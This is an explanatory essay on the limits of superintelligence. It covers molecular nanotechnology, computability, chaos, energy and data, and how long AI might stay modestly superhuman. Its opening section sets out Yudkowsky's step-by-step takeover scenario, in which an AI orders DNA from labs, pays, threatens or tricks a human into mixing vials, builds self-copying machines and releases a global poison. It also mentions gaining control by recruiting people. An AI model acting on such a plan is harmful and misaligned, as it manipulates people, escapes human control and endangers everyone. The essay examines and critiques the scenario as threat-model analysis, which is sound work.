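A much more intelligent AI could still need people to build things for it, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, has argued that it might need very little help. He draws on the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that molecule-sized machines could build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Living cells already do something similar. A bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes.

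In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky describes one possible route:

1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold well enough to design new ones that work together.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and post them to customers.
3. It pays, threatens or tricks one person into mixing the contents of the vials.
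4. The proteins assemble into a simple molecular factory that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker.
5. That factory builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has advanced machines that can copy themselves.

The AI would need only a network connection, some money and one helper, so it could avoid most of the obstacles that robots, power stations and armies present. In a later version, the machines live on sunlight and air, spread around the world and release a poison everywhere at once. Yudkowsky presents these scenarios as the least a superintelligence could do, and expects a real one to find something better.

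Chemists have disputed whether such machines are possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that the "fingers" of an atom-by-atom builder would be too fat to fit where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the protein-making machinery in cells builds complex molecules without them. Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing could become. Living cells show that some self-copying molecular machines are possible, but they don't show that the far tougher and more versatile machines in these scenarios are possible.

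A second objection is that the AI would have to experiment. Suppose the first factory needs 20 new parts, and the AI is 90% sure of each one. If the chances are independent, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 will work on the first attempt. With 100 parts, the chance is less than one in 30,000. The AI could learn from its failures, but each round of ordering, mixing and measuring might take a week, so 30 rounds would take seven months. The AI would also need somebody to run the measurements, so more people might become suspicious.

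The first step of Yudkowsky's route, predicting the shapes of proteins, has largely happened. AlphaFold does this very well, but it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Nobody has a comparable dataset for molecular factories. Still, a system far better than AlphaFold might need less data, and it could test thousands of designs in each round.

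The last difficulty is manufacturing useful quantities. Smalley calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of an ordinary material. Machines that copied themselves would avoid this problem. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so 50 doublings would produce about a kilogram. At 20 minutes per doubling, that would take about 17 hours. Real bacteria soon run out of food, and artificial machines would also need raw materials, energy and protection from damage. The speed of production would therefore depend much more on the machines' surroundings than on how fast one machine could work.

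An AI could take over without any of this technology. It could gain lasting control by recruiting people, or people could hand it control of the economy and the armed forces one task at a time. Molecular machines would mainly let it take over with less help and less warning. They could also make it self-sufficient without a long build-up of robots and chip factories. If such machines are impossible, a takeover would probably be slower and more visible, but it could still happen.

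### What no intelligence could do

Some tasks are impossible for any computer. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. For similar reasons, a superintelligence couldn't have a general method for proving, for every successor it might design, whether it would behave as intended. It could still check many particular designs and choose only from those.

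Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. A lorry that has to visit 30 cities and return home has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 140,000 years. But mathematicians have found the shortest tour of tens of thousands of points with methods that don't check every route. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess by searching every possible game, but wouldn't have to play perfectly to beat everyone. Some supposed limits may also be wrong. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long any method must take to solve certain logic puzzles.

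Chaos limits how far ahead a superintelligence could predict, as it does for anyone making long-range plans. In the simplest cases, each halving of the measurement error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Weather may be harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on the range of forecasts, however good the measurements.

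Suppose an error that affects weather patterns 500 kilometres across takes five days to spread to patterns twice as large. In a standard model of turbulence, each step at half the size takes only 63% as long. An error that started at 250 kilometres would need about three days to reach 500, one that started at 125 would need about two days to reach 250, and so on. Even an error that started at an infinitesimal size would ruin the forecast after

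5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Measuring the weather every 500 kilometres allows forecasts five days ahead. Measuring every 250 kilometres adds three days, but going from every kilometre to every half kilometre adds only about an hour. In this model, even a superintelligence with a sensor in every cubic metre of air couldn't forecast the weather three weeks ahead.

Being unable to predict far ahead wouldn't necessarily make an AI less powerful. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without predicting the weather, because it keeps correcting the temperature. An AI could likewise make short forecasts, act on them and adjust. Its opponents would also face the same limit.

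The speed of light would matter more to a mind that thought faster. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back. For an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, that would be like waiting a day and a half for a reply. Such an AI would have to let its distant parts make many decisions on their own, and they might come to disagree.

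Energy sets a limit too, but today's computers are far from it. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip uses about 120 million times as much for each operation. Even if an operation had to erase a thousand bits, efficiency could still improve 100,000-fold. The supply of energy could run short much sooner. If AI used all the world's electricity and its consumption then grew 2.5-fold each year, after about twelve years it would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth provides.

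### How much data can reveal

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence would need remarkably little evidence. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. But considering a theory is much easier than confirming it, and Newton's theory fits the same three frames. To choose between them, the reasoner would need a case where their predictions differ, such as starlight passing the Sun, which bends about twice as much in Einstein's theory.

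Extra intelligence can extract more from data, but only up to the information the data contains. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 10,000 tosses, however intelligent the observer. Greater intelligence would usually help by finding a more informative experiment, such as examining the coin's shape.

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is the upper bound on this kind of learning. It starts with every computable explanation of its surroundings and, like the Legg-Hutter measure, gives shorter ones more weight. When an explanation makes a wrong prediction, AIXI discards it or reduces its weight. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged across the remaining explanations. It doesn't need a separate instinct to explore, because it tries something new whenever the expected benefit of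 learning outweighs the reward it gives up.

No agent does better than AIXI on average over those environments, weighted in the same way, but another agent can still beat it in a particular one. AIXI would also need infinite computing power. Its standard version can't represent itself as part of the world, so it couldn't reason properly about somebody switching it off, though Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that addresses this. AIXI is a limit on how well an agent can learn and choose. If it could only print answers in a sealed room, it would depend on its readers as much as any other machine would.

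AI could far exceed human ability within these limits. Genewein and colleagues emphasise that we can't infer from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate, because good approximations might be enough, and we usually can't know how good an approximation will be until somebody finds it.

### How long AI might stay modestly superhuman

AI might spend a long time well below those limits. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, called the period when AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work "intermediate superintelligence". He expected it to be messy and to last for years, if not decades, without necessarily ending in an intelligence explosion.

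Newman starts by explaining why talent matters. People break a large project into parts, and those into smaller parts, and differences in efficiency at each level multiply. A poor planner who used twice as many steps and took twice as long over each would take four times as long overall. An AI that needed 10% less time at each of ten levels would finish in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. A modestly superhuman AI could therefore be far more productive than people on the most complex work.

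Much of AI research is routine, and training runs take time and money however clever the researchers are. Newman didn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. He sets out that the figure would be nearer three if progress comes from many small experiments, and nearer a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data would support. He also noticed that computers' lead over people was enormous at multiplication but much smaller at chess. If harder and more open-ended tasks leave less room for improvement, human ability may already be fairly close to the limit on some of them.

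Newman wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, and his doubts that AI could handle large programming projects are out of date. The acceleration at Anthropic makes a timeline of decades look less likely, at least for skills that improve through software alone. His point about waiting for experiments holds up better, and it applies even more to medicine, manufacturing and war than to AI research.

The length of this period depends mostly on the pace of research. Suppose that getting from modestly superhuman to godlike AI would take 30 years at the old rate of progress. At twice that rate, it would take 15 years. In the kind of explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo debated, with ten years of progress every six months, it would take 18 months.

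Newman hoped that people would use these years to practise managing AI smarter than themselves, and that some failures would be serious enough to prompt action but still recoverable. Ord fears that self-improvement would make the jump from one model to the next too large for that. A company could keep the jumps smaller by limiting how much each new model improves on the last, but this would slow its progress, and its competitors might not do the same.
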